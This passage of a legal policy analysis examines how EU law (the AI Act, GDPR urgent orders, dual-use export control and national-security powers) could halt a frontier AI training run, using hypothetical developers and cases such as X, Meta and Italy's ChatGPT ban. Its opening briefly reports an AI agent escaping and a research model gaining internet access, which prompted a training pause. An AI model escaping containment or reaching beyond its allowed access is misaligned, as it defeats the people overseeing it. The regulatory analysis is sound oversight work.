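Pandit also warned that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses a different one. A case for halting one model might therefore not cover the next training run. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs. He told Soares that it can obtain access to models, evaluate them, require mitigation and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", but he did not mention stopping training.

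Opening formal proceedings could even deprive the Commission of its fastest tool. If it opens them in December and another agent escapes in January, it will be too late for interim measures, and the Commission may have to rely on the slower procedure under Article 93. The case may not produce a precedent either. If the companies offered commitments on containment and the Commission made them binding, no court would decide whether the Act covers testing.

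### OpenAI's voluntary pause

While the Commission was collecting answers, OpenAI voluntarily paused training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

No European authority appears to have ordered the pause. The Commission said in December that it had "only sent requests for information", which rules out a formal order from Brussels. Informal pressure is possible, because Regnier said in September that the Commission was in close contact with the companies. Soares also reports that, four days before the pause began, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. But none of these statements connects the Commission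 with OpenAI's decision.

The pause lasted 11 days. A pause of that length would cost developer B about €10.6 million in idle chips. A large developer can evidently bear that cost if it thinks the reason is good enough. But OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was solved. If the Commission had disagreed on 1 October, it would have had no binding commitment or enforceable measure to keep the training suspended.

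## Using data protection law to stop training

A national data protection authority can order a company to stop processing personal data, even if the company sells nothing. The power comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Large text datasets almost always contain personal data, such as names, biographies and social media posts, so an authority could interrupt A's run as well as B's. But a developer that removes the disputed data can usually keep training the same model on the same chips.

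### Why the GDPR covers unreleased models

The GDPR applies to processing, which means almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including collecting it and training on it. It applies whether or not a product results. The GDPR relaxes some duties for scientific research but does not exempt research, so calling its run research helps A much less than it does under the AI Act.

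The GDPR applies only if the company has a connection with the Union. An office in the Union is enough if the training is linked to that office's activities, wherever the computers are. If A has no office in the Union and only rents the cluster, the GDPR may not cover A. It would still cover the owner of the data centre, since authorities usually treat hosting companies as processors (companies that handle data on someone else's behalf). But processors have narrower duties, mainly about security and following instructions, and an authority would have to show that the owner had broken one of them.

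Developer C may fall outside the GDPR, which excludes activities beyond the scope of Union law, such as national security.

### What an authority must show

Article 58(2)(f) lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The authority normally has to find an infringement first, and the obvious one is the lack of a legal basis. No developer can ask everyone on the internet for consent, so most rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing for a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override.

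In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, explained how to apply this to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The developer must have a lawful, clearly defined and real interest, and must need the personal data to pursue it. The authority then weighs that interest against the rights of the people concerned. It can consider how much data the developer uses, whether the developer scraped the data against people's wishes, and whether they could reasonably have expected this use.

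B would probably pass the first test, because the EDPB accepts developing a chatbot as a possible legitimate interest. Whether it passes the other two depends on the data. B has a fair case for ordinary web pages, since it could hardly remove every name from them. Its case is much weaker for posts that users wrote before anyone told them about AI training.

A company that ignores a ban risks a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For B, the maximum would be €400 million, compared with €300 million under the AI Act.

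### Which authority may act

When processing affects people in several member states, the data protection authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment takes the lead. That country may not be the one where the cluster is. Under Article 60 of the GDPR, the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board decides, usually after at least another month. These steps follow the investigation, so the ordinary procedure is too slow to stop a 90-day run.

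Article 66 provides a faster route. In exceptional circumstances, any authority concerned may immediately adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which is due within two weeks. In July 2023, Norway's authority used Article 66 to ban Meta's behavioural advertising there. At the end of October, the EDPB told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

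Ireland, where many large American technology companies have their European headquarters, has its own urgent procedure. Section 134 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (Revised Acts, 2018) lets the Data Protection Commission (DPC) ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. The DPC can apply before it finishes an investigation if there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. If that process is too slow, the court can make an interim order without hearing the company first. The interim order lasts up to seven working days and takes effect as soon as someone tells the company about it and produces a copy. A developer that disobeys a court order is in contempt of court and faces penalties beyond a fine.

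### X and Meta paused without a judgment

The DPC first used section 134 on 8 August 2024, against X, over the training of the chatbot Grok. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of public posts by EU and EEA users that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reports that the DPC had asked for much more, seeking an order covering the use of X users' data to train any AI system. X called the orders "draconian" and said they would stop it from running essential parts of its platform. The judge found the application urgent but never had to rule on it. On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent, its lawyer told the court that X had already deleted the data, and the judge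 struck out the case.

The case shows that a regulator can get a result within a day of going to court. But that was 93 days after the processing began, and the example run would have finished by then. X also gave up only one set of posts and did not give up the model, and xAI released Grok-3 five months later.

Meta's pause lasted longer. In June 2024, after talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to postpone training on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU and EEA. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter outputs. The DPC issued no ban, and the agreement did not limit Meta's training on other data.

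A German consumer organisation tried to stop the resumption, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction on 23 May 2025. The court accepted, on a preliminary view, that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts. Hamburg's data protection authority had begun an urgency procedure under Article 66, but dropped it after the ruling. The ruling does not bind other courts or finally settle the question, but B's lawyers would cite it against any authority that claimed training on public posts was plainly unlawful.

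### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone furthest in issuing formal orders. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR to temporarily ban OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. At the time, OpenAI had no establishment in the Union, so the Garante did not have to defer to a lead authority. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered OpenAI to take various measures. Within weeks, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training.

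The Garante then fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly because OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis before it trained its models. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision on grounds of jurisdiction alone (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, and the judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to that authority. The judge did not decide whether the training had been lawful.

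*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that OpenAI's alleged breaches in 2022 and 2023 happened before Ireland had any connection with them, so perhaps no authority can now punish them. This is a serious problem for fines but less so for a halt order. OpenAI says it set up the subsidiary in March 2023, and recognition came almost 11 months later. A developer that set up a subsidiary on the first day of the example run would probably still be waiting for recognition when the run ended. The court also listed Article 66 among the exceptions that let a national authority act even when another authority leads.

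### Orders since 2025

No data protection authority in the Union appears to have banned a training run in 2025 or 2026. In January 2025 Italy's Garante restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data, and the restriction was still in force in March 2026. It keeps the service out of Italy but does not stop DeepSeek from training in China. The Garante (2026) also reports a warning about tools that can produce deepfakes, including Grok and ChatGPT, but the warning was addressed to their users.

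A court might pause an order to halt training while the company appeals, as happened with an order against TikTok. In 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to suspend transfers of European users' data to China and fined it €530 million. An appeal in Ireland automatically freezes a fine but not a suspension order, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, so TikTok had to ask for a stay, and the High Court granted one.

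In 2026 the Irish Supreme Court made such stays harder to get. According to the law firm ByrneWallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* (2026), the court called them "wholly exceptional" where an order protects the rights of many users, and it normally requires the company to show a strong case. The court still left TikTok's stay in place because the appeal had already been heard. B would therefore have to comply with a suspension order from the DPC unless it quickly persuaded a court to grant a stay. However, the DPC's investigation of TikTok took more than three years. It began in September 2021, according to the High Court's *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025).

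### Erasing a dataset or a model

A ban on further processing would leave B with its checkpoints. The EDPB's opinion deals with this problem more directly than anything in the AI Act. Under the opinion, an authority can fine a developer that trained unlawfully, restrict the processing temporarily, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

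To decide whether a measure is proportionate, the authority may consider factors such as the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider remedies the developer can apply itself, such as retraining. Deleting a model is therefore a last resort, and B would offer to retrain or filter first.

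If B can prove that its model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. The EDPB calls a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A bare claim is not enough, and B would find anonymity hard to prove for a large language model that can recite facts about living people. Even if B succeeds, the authority may still take measures against the original training.

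The opinion does not bind companies or courts. It carries weight with the authorities, because the EDPB can overrule one that departs from it.

### The example run

Suppose that on day 10 a former employee tells the DPC that B, which has its European headquarters in Ireland, is training on millions of European users' posts without informing them. The DPC spends ten days preparing its evidence, as long as the Garante took in 2023, and obtains an interim order on day 20. By then B has completed 22% of the run and has a checkpoint trained with about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold.

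| Route | Earliest result | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish interim order | Day 20 | Up to seven working days | The DPC must then win a contested hearing |
| Provisional ban under Article 66 | Day 20 | Up to three months | It applies only on the authority's own territory |
| Ordinary decision under Article 60 | After the run | Until B complies or a court intervenes | Speed |

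The ban under Article 66 looks most powerful if the authority in the cluster's own country adopts it. Three months of idle chips would cost B about €87 million, as much as the whole run. But Norway and Italy used their urgent powers to protect people on their own territory. Using them to shut down a cluster that processes data from all over Europe would be new.

B can shorten any of these measures by removing the posts. If filtering the dataset takes five days, B loses about €4.8 million before resuming training. The DPC could object that the checkpoint was already trained on some of the disputed posts. Developers usually shuffle their data, so about a fifth of the posts would have been used by day 20. In the worst case, B deletes the checkpoint and starts again, which costs another €19 million and adds 20 days. B would still end up with a model of the same size and probably much the same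 capabilities.

To stop the run for good, an authority would have to target the whole dataset, because B can do without one platform's posts. B cannot easily remove all personal data from trillions of words of web text, so a ban on using any personal data would stop ordinary pre-training until B found other data, such as computer code or text written by another model. To justify that ban, the authority would have to show that B has no legitimate interest in using any of the personal data, or has broken the GDPR so broadly that no smaller remedy would work. It would probably fail, given the EDPB's opinion and the Cologne ruling.

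### Privacy law as a safety tool

An official who fears what B's model will be able to do may look for a privacy breach. There is some justification for this, because authorities choose their own priorities and an infringement is still unlawful if the official also had another concern. The EDPB tells authorities to consider risks beyond privacy, including malicious use, when they weigh a developer's interest, and to check for controls against phishing and disinformation.

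Protecting personal data and protecting the public sometimes require the same action. If thieves steal a checkpoint that contains personal data, the theft is a personal data breach as well as a serious security failure. B normally has to report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours, sooner than the five days that the AI code of practice allows. A ban on processing until B has secured the cluster would protect the people in the dataset and everyone else.

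The objection is that a public authority may use a power only for the purpose for which it was granted. Under the GDPR, that purpose is to protect people when their data is processed and to let data flow freely within the Union. The Court of Justice treats an EU act as a misuse of powers if its exclusive or main purpose differs from the stated one, or if it evades a procedure that the treaties prescribe. National courts apply similar rules to national authorities. If the DPC's internal emails were mainly about biological weapons and hardly mentioned users' posts, B would have a good case.

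Even an order that survived in court would be badly suited to protecting safety. It would have to end once B had repaired the privacy breach, even if the model was still dangerous, and authorities could not issue one against an equally dangerous model trained on lawful data. Data protection authorities also have little expertise in judging such dangers. An official should use the GDPR only if the privacy breach would justify the same order on its own.

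### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The part of the Digital Omnibus amending the AI Act is in force, but the part amending the GDPR is still a proposal. The Commission's draft would add an Article 88c that expressly recognises legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. Member states opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that the latest compromise mentioned the idea only in a recital. On 21 October, the Council restored it to the articles as Article 88bis.

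The privacy group noyb, which brings many of Europe's GDPR complaints, argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make nearly all processing for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), reads it more narrowly, as letting companies rely on legitimate interest but still requiring them to weigh it against people's rights and let people object. This reading fits the text's reference to Article 6(1)(f) better, because that provision requires the weighing. But noyb has a point that the safeguards the Council added mostly repeat existing duties.

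The Council would also allow health data and other sensitive information in a training set if it got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. This would make it harder to justify deleting a model because of a few sensitive records. Companies would also have to report a data breach only if it posed a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

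None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It can negotiate with the Council only after that. If B started the example run today, it would finish in early March, almost certainly under the current rules.

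## Why export control does not reach a domestic run

Export control governs what leaves the Union, so it does not reach a training run by an EU company on EU machines. This is true even though its purpose is security, the chips in the example cluster are on the EU's control list, and a national authority can impose a licence requirement by writing to the exporter. An official can use it mainly to keep a developer from sending a checkpoint abroad and finishing the run there.

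### The acts that need a licence

The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. A dual-use item is one with both civil and military uses, and the term includes software and technology as well as goods. The regulation does not restrict owning or using such items. It covers five acts:

| Act | What it means | Does the example run involve it? |
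|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending goods out of the EU's customs territory, or sending software or technology out electronically | No |
| Brokering | Arranging or making deals that move items from one non-EU country to another | No |
| Technical assistance | Providing a technical service abroad, or to a foreign resident who is visiting the Union | No, if everyone involved lives in the Union |
| Transit | Moving non-EU goods through the Union to a destination outside it | No |
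| Transfer within the Union | Sending items from one member state to another | Only if the developer and the cluster are in different member states |

An exporter always needs an authorisation to export items listed in Annex I. Article 4, the catch-all clause, extends the requirement to unlisted items if the authority tells the exporter that they may be intended for certain uses. Those uses are chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter who knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. In 16 member states, including Belgium in part, grounds for suspicion are enough, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026).

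The catch-all clause covers ordinary military use only in countries under an arms embargo, so it does not apply to Developer C, which trains for a European defence ministry.

### Following the run from start to finish

Suppose B is an EU company, and its offices and the cluster are in Finland. Before the run, the data centre's owner imports 20,000 chips, but the Dual-Use Regulation does not control imports. On day 0, B copies its code and data onto the cluster. The chips then run for 90 days, which uses listed goods but does not export them. B saves its checkpoints, and on day 90 the finished weights, in the same building. B does not need a licence for any of these steps, so the Finnish authority has nothing to refuse or revoke.

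Little changes if B's offices are in Ireland and it sends the code to Finland. Article 11 requires a licence for transfers within the Union only for the items in Annex IV, a short list of especially sensitive goods and technology. A member state may require one for other items only if three conditions are met: the operator or the authority knows that the items will end up outside the Union, exporting them directly would need a licence, and nobody will process them in the second member state. B's code stays in Finland, so it does not meet the first condition. The Official Journal of the European Union lists 14 member states that use this option at least in part, but France, which is due to host Europe's largest cluster, does not.

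A real run may cross borders. B might back up its checkpoints in the United States or split the training between Finland and Norway, which is outside the EU's customs territory. It might also give engineers in California access to the checkpoint folder. Giving them access can be an export even if B sends nothing, because the definition includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union. However, B would need a licence only if the checkpoints were listed or a catch-all or national rule covered them. Even then, B could close the folder to California and keep training in Finland.

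### The list covers chips but not weights

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added advanced AI chips to Annex I in November 2025. The entry, 3A501.a.16, covers chips with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more. This figure is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The chips in the example run perform 1,000 trillion operations per second. If those are 16-bit operations, as is usual for such figures, each chip scores 16,000, well above the threshold.

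The 2025 text contains a mistake that could confuse an exporter. It gives 300 trillion operations at 16 bits as an example that meets the threshold, but that comes to only 4,800. The correct figure is 375 trillion.

The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists a new entry, 4A507, for computers that contain these chips. Exporting a server from the example cluster would therefore need a licence. The size of the cluster makes no legal difference. Annex I also has an older measure of computer performance, but the European Commission's notes exclude adding up the performance of processors connected by a local network, so the law in effect treats the cluster as many separate machines.

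The latest version of Annex I, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software company AEB, reports that the new version expands the chip list and adds more chipmaking equipment. Neither AEB's summary nor the summary of the 2025 changes mentions model weights, and Annex I appears to have no entry for them.

An official could try to fit weights under an existing entry, because Annex I also controls some "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use listed goods. The 2025 update added algorithms to the technical data this includes. But the information must be *required* for a listed item, such as a missile component. A general-purpose model almost certainly does not meet that test, though a model trained specifically to design such components might.

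In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a direct export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control applied from 10^26 training operations, so it would not have covered the example model. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### National lists for chips and quantum computers

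Under Article 9, a member state may control exports of unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, 19 member states have such rules. Most are general powers, but some are detailed lists.

Finland's list is the most relevant to AI. It covers GPUs, TPUs and related computers and technology, according to Lester's *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). The Finnish and EU entries for AI chips differ, according to *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland. An exporter must use the EU entry if it applies, and the Finnish entry covers chips that the EU entry does not cover.

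Germany's list covers quantum computers with 34 or more qubits (the basic units of quantum computing) if their error rate is low enough. France has controlled quantum computers since 2024, Spain's list includes them, and Annex I added an entry for them in 2025. These controls don't affect the example run, which uses ordinary chips. Lithuania has a much less targeted rule that bans exports of a long list of goods, including computers and integrated circuits, through its road crossings into non-EU countries.

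Article 10 gives national lists some effect in other member states. If Finland lists a chip, a company in another member state needs a licence to export it, but only after that state's authority has told the company of a possible security or human rights concern. Like Article 9, this rule applies only to exports.

### Basic research and public information

Annex I exempts technology "in the public domain" and transfers that count as "basic scientific research". The research must aim mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, not at a specific practical goal. The research exemption is therefore narrower than the AI Act's exclusion for development before release, which also covers commercial work. It would probably cover a paper by Developer A on why large models learn, but not the technology behind a new coding assistant.

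Even if the EU listed model weights, the public-domain exemption would normally cover any model that its developer had already published for everyone to download. Yet sending the same weights, unpublished, to one foreign customer would need a licence. A lawyer could argue that the first upload is an export, because the weights are not yet public when it begins. The wording supports that argument, but a licence requirement would do little good once copies were circulating.

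It is less clear whether the exemptions limit the catch-all clause in Article 4. They appear in Annex I, while Article 4 covers items outside that annex and does not mention the exemptions. Article 8, on technical assistance, expressly repeats them. This suggests that the legislators extended the exemptions where they wanted them to apply, so an authority could argue that Article 4 covers even public information intended for a weapons programme.

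### Trade rules with a security purpose

The Dual-Use Regulation is based on Article 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers trade policy. Trade policy is an exclusive Union competence, so member states may legislate in this area only to implement Union law or when the Union empowers them to. Yet national authorities decide who may export what.

In two judgments of October 1995, the Court of Justice held that a restriction on exports belongs to trade policy even if its purpose is to protect security. Otherwise, a member state could leave the common trade policy by citing security. In *Werner*, Germany had refused to let a company export a vacuum furnace to Libya. In *Leifer*, German prosecutors had charged several people with supplying chemical plant and products to Iraq without licences.

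But the Court also let Germany keep its controls. The Union's general export rules allowed national restrictions on grounds of public security, which the Court held to include a country's external security. A serious disturbance to foreign relations could therefore justify refusing a licence, as long as the national measure was proportionate. Article 4(8) of the current regulation preserves the member states' right to restrict exports under those general rules.

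The judgments do not help an official who wants to stop a domestic run, because the Court's reasoning depends on how a measure affects trade with other countries. A restriction on that trade remains trade policy even when its purpose is security, but a security purpose alone does not make a ban on domestic training trade policy.

The Union decides which acts and items to control, and national authorities grant, refuse, suspend and revoke export licences. They consider national foreign and security policy, because the treaties leave national security to the member states. In 2024 they authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The Commission issues no licences, so the AI Office could not use this law to stop even a genuine export.

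The responsible authority is in the member state where the exporter is established or, if the exporter is outside the Union, where the items are. If an Irish company wanted to export chips located in Finland to China, Ireland would have to consult Finland. Finland would normally have ten working days to object, and its objection would bind Ireland.

### What an authority could block

An authority could stop listed chips from leaving the Union. This may slow a developer in the destination country, but it does not restrict a European run. It might even help one, because chips that cannot be exported are available to rent in the Union.

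Blocking the export of weights would be more useful. Suppose A pauses its run on day 40 under pressure from a government. It has a checkpoint trained with about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company with a cluster in Texas. If A can send the checkpoint there, the sister company can finish the remaining 50 days of training beyond the reach of European authorities, and a halt order would achieve very little.

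The catch-all clause would probably not prevent the transfer, because the United States is not under an EU arms embargo and nobody suspects a weapons programme. A national rule under Article 9 might prevent it. Finnish law, for example, allows the authority to require a licence for an unlisted item if its intended use would significantly endanger public security or Finland's national security. The authority could argue that resuming a dangerous run is such a use, though it would need good evidence that sending the checkpoint to an allied country endangers Finland. Once the authority lawfully informed A of the requirement, A could not send the checkpoint without a licence. National law determines how long the authority may take to decide on the licence.

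A court would probably reject an objection from A that weights are neither software nor technology, the only things the regulation treats as exported when someone sends them electronically. A file of numbers is not a program in the narrow sense, but a computer runs the model by combining those numbers with a small amount of code, and the rule is meant to cover valuable know-how that crosses borders electronically. If A carried the weights out on a disk, the ordinary rules on exporting goods would apply.

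The question is harder if the developer is a foreign company that rents the Finnish cluster from abroad through the cloud. The chips stay in Finland, and the customer receives computing power, which is neither goods nor software. On the ordinary meaning of the definition, this is not an export. Recital 11 of the regulation mentions "transmissions to a cloud", but it concerns companies that store controlled software or technology on servers abroad. Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have published guidance that treats renting out chips as an export.

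A better argument relies on Article 8, which covers technical assistance related to listed items. The definition of technical assistance includes "any other technical service", which could cover managing a cluster of listed chips for a foreign customer. If the authority informed the data centre's owner that the customer might be developing biological weapons, the owner would need a licence to continue. By refusing the licence, the authority could stop a training run on EU territory. This is the closest the regulation comes to a halt order, but it requires a foreign customer and one of the uses in the catch-all clause.

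The argument is also weaker if the owner merely supplies machines and electricity, because that is hardly technical support. Article 8 exempts assistance to residents of the United States and several other partner countries. A Chinese customer is not exempt, but ordinary military use is a ground for control only if China is under an arms embargo as the regulation defines it. That is doubtful, because the regulation requires a formal decision or common position, and the EU's embargo on China is based on a political declaration from 1989.

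Germany has a wider national power under Section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act. In individual cases, the government can restrict transactions and actions, or order a company to act, to avert a danger to essential security interests. A cloud contract with a foreign customer is foreign trade in services, so Germany could plausibly use this power to suspend it. But the Act governs foreign trade, so the power would not extend to a German developer training on a German cluster for its own use.

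### The American order of June 2026

According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of the new US licensing system, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. No European authority could use the Dual-Use Regulation to withdraw a model from the whole Union, because the Commission issues no licences and the regulation barely restricts sales within the Union.

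A national authority could put pressure on a developer by restricting exports of its weights, but the developer could continue training. The restriction would hurt a company that delivers models to foreign customers to run on their own servers. It would hurt less if the customers used the model over the internet, because they would not receive the weights. Whether such access counts as making software "available" abroad is as uncertain as the status of rented chips.

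### Who should control exports

The main pressure for centralisation comes from how the EU updates Annex I. The list traditionally follows international arrangements, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members include Russia and decide by consensus. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission looked for a way to control items that a few members had blocked but others supported. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* reports that the Commission identified its own power to amend Annex I under Article 17 as a possible solution.

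The Commission used that power in 2025, after all the member states had told it in May that they accepted commitments to control additional items. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* overstates the change by presenting it as a transfer of control to Brussels, because licensing stayed with the member states. Article 17 allows only changes that follow from commitments the governments have accepted, so the Commission could not list model weights on its own initiative.

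The case for going further rests partly on the Dutch experience. Under American pressure, the Netherlands restricted the Dutch company ASML's exports of advanced chipmaking machines. Holland High Tech reports that the Commission wants to spare individual member states from facing such pressure alone. The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis called the 2025 step "vital for the economic security of European companies". Common rules would also stop exporters from looking for the most lenient member state.

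In 2018 a group of governments that included Finland, Ireland and Sweden opposed a similar plan for a separate EU list for surveillance technology, arguing that controls other countries did not share would damage European industry. Central licensing would raise a further objection, because decisions may depend on secret intelligence and on relations with particular countries. Member states would be reluctant to share that intelligence and would still have to deal with the diplomatic consequences.

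The Commission is evaluating the whole regulation. It opened a consultation in the summer of 2026, according to the Finnish foreign ministry's *Export Control News*. The evaluation could clarify the status of weights and rented computing. The Commission could settle much of the cloud question sooner by issuing guidance, which recital 11 encourages.

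## What a member state can do on grounds of national security

A member state is better placed than the Commission to stop a training run, because it can act against a danger whether or not anyone sells the model. It still needs a basis in its own law, and no member state appears to have a statute written for this purpose. A minister would have to use a law made for requisitions, energy shortages, foreign takeovers or police work. Police laws fit best, but they require evidence of a specific danger.

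### What the treaties leave to the states

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". This prevents the Union from interfering in genuine national security work, such as developer C's run for a defence ministry. It also leaves governments room to act on their own against a run they consider dangerous, including A's or B's. But a minister cannot cite the article as the legal basis for an order against a company.

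Lawyers disagree about how much of C's protection comes from the treaty itself. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act bases the Act's military exclusion on Article 4(2) of the treaty and on public international law, which governs the use of lethal force. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, argue that the treaty did not require the Act to exempt defence or national security, because the Court of Justice has held that a security purpose does not make EU law inapplicable. Their argument is fairly strong for a private contractor like C, which the legislators could probably have covered, but weaker for a laboratory inside the armed forces.

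Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so the ministry could refuse to tell the Commission what C is training. The article further allows a state to take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests, provided they concern the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material.

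A 1958 Council list defines which products count as war material. It includes military electronics but predates modern software. In *InsTiimi* (2012), which concerned a turntable that the Finnish forces bought for electronic warfare tests, the Court held that equipment with civilian uses qualifies only if it was specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. A model trained on classified sensor data to find targets might pass that test, but a general-purpose model that a ministry buys would not. Article 346 therefore helps a state shield C but does little to help it halt A or B, neither of which makes weapons.

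### A military exclusion for systems but not models

Read literally, the EU AI Act's defence exclusion covers a targeting system but not the general-purpose model inside it. The second paragraph of Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not mention models, although Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI systems or AI models". Under recital 97, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model alone is not a system.

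The gap does not affect C during training, because the research exclusion in Article 2(8) covers models whatever their purpose. It could matter at delivery, because if C hands over the weights under a paid contract, it has arguably placed a model with systemic risk on the market.

C's best defence is the first paragraph of Article 2(3), which is not limited to systems. It preserves the member states' competences for national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the task, and a company that trains a model for a ministry is carrying out such a task. The Commission could reply that Union law partly governs purchases from private defence companies, since a directive regulates defence procurement. A court would probably still side with C, because otherwise the Commission could demand access to the weights of a military model.

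C would lose this protection if it sold the same model to a hospital group. Recital 24 brings a military system back under the Act if anyone uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily, and the same should apply to a model. However, the Commission might not find out about the sale. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports that no single EU institution can track what happens to AI systems from the European Defence Fund once the projects end.

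### When a security purpose is not enough

A government that halts a training run for security reasons may still have to comply with EU law. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, a group of cases from the United Kingdom, France and Belgium about laws that made telecoms companies store or hand over data about their customers' communications. Several governments argued that an EU privacy directive could not apply because the laws protected national security. The Court disagreed (*Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). States define their own security interests, but *Privacy International* held that a security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

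In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that the EU Court of Justice distinguishes between what a state does itself and what it makes private companies do. Only national law applies when intelligence services tap a cable themselves, but EU law also applies when they order a telecoms company to store data. She argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not make this distinction and so conflicts with the Court's case law.

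A developer would cite both judgments, because a halt order is an obligation on a private company. But the judgments depend on an EU rule that covers the activity, which in 2020 was the directive on electronic communications. No comparable EU rule covers training as such, so the developer would have to rely on something more general, such as free movement.

The Court did allow governments to order companies to retain everyone's communications data if a serious threat to national security is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it. A minister who modelled an order to halt a training run on these rules would set out the evidence of the threat, set an end date and expect a judge to read the order within days.

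The Court, as Vogiatzoglou quotes it, also defined national security as covering activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. The "general and permanent risk" of disturbances, even serious ones, falls under public security instead. She finds this line hard to draw. For a training run, it falls roughly between evidence of a threat and a forecast of one. If the intelligence services learn that a terrorist group has an accomplice on B's staff, the threat is specific and present. The prediction that a larger model will be more dangerous than a smaller one is closer to a general risk.

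Public security can also justify a restriction on free movement. In *Campus Oil* (1984), Ireland had required importers to buy some of their petrol from a state-owned refinery. The Court accepted this because a country cannot function without fuel, even though the rule also served economic aims. The later cases are stricter. On 4 June 2002 the Court struck down France's veto rights over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because investors could not tell when the government would use them. The same day it upheld Belgium's powers over its gas network. Those powers applied to specified decisions, had fixed time limits and required the government to give reasons that a court could check. In *Xella* (2023), Hungary had blocked the purchase of a quarry to protect the local supply of gravel, sand and clay. The Court did not consider the risk to that supply a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to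 a fundamental interest of society.

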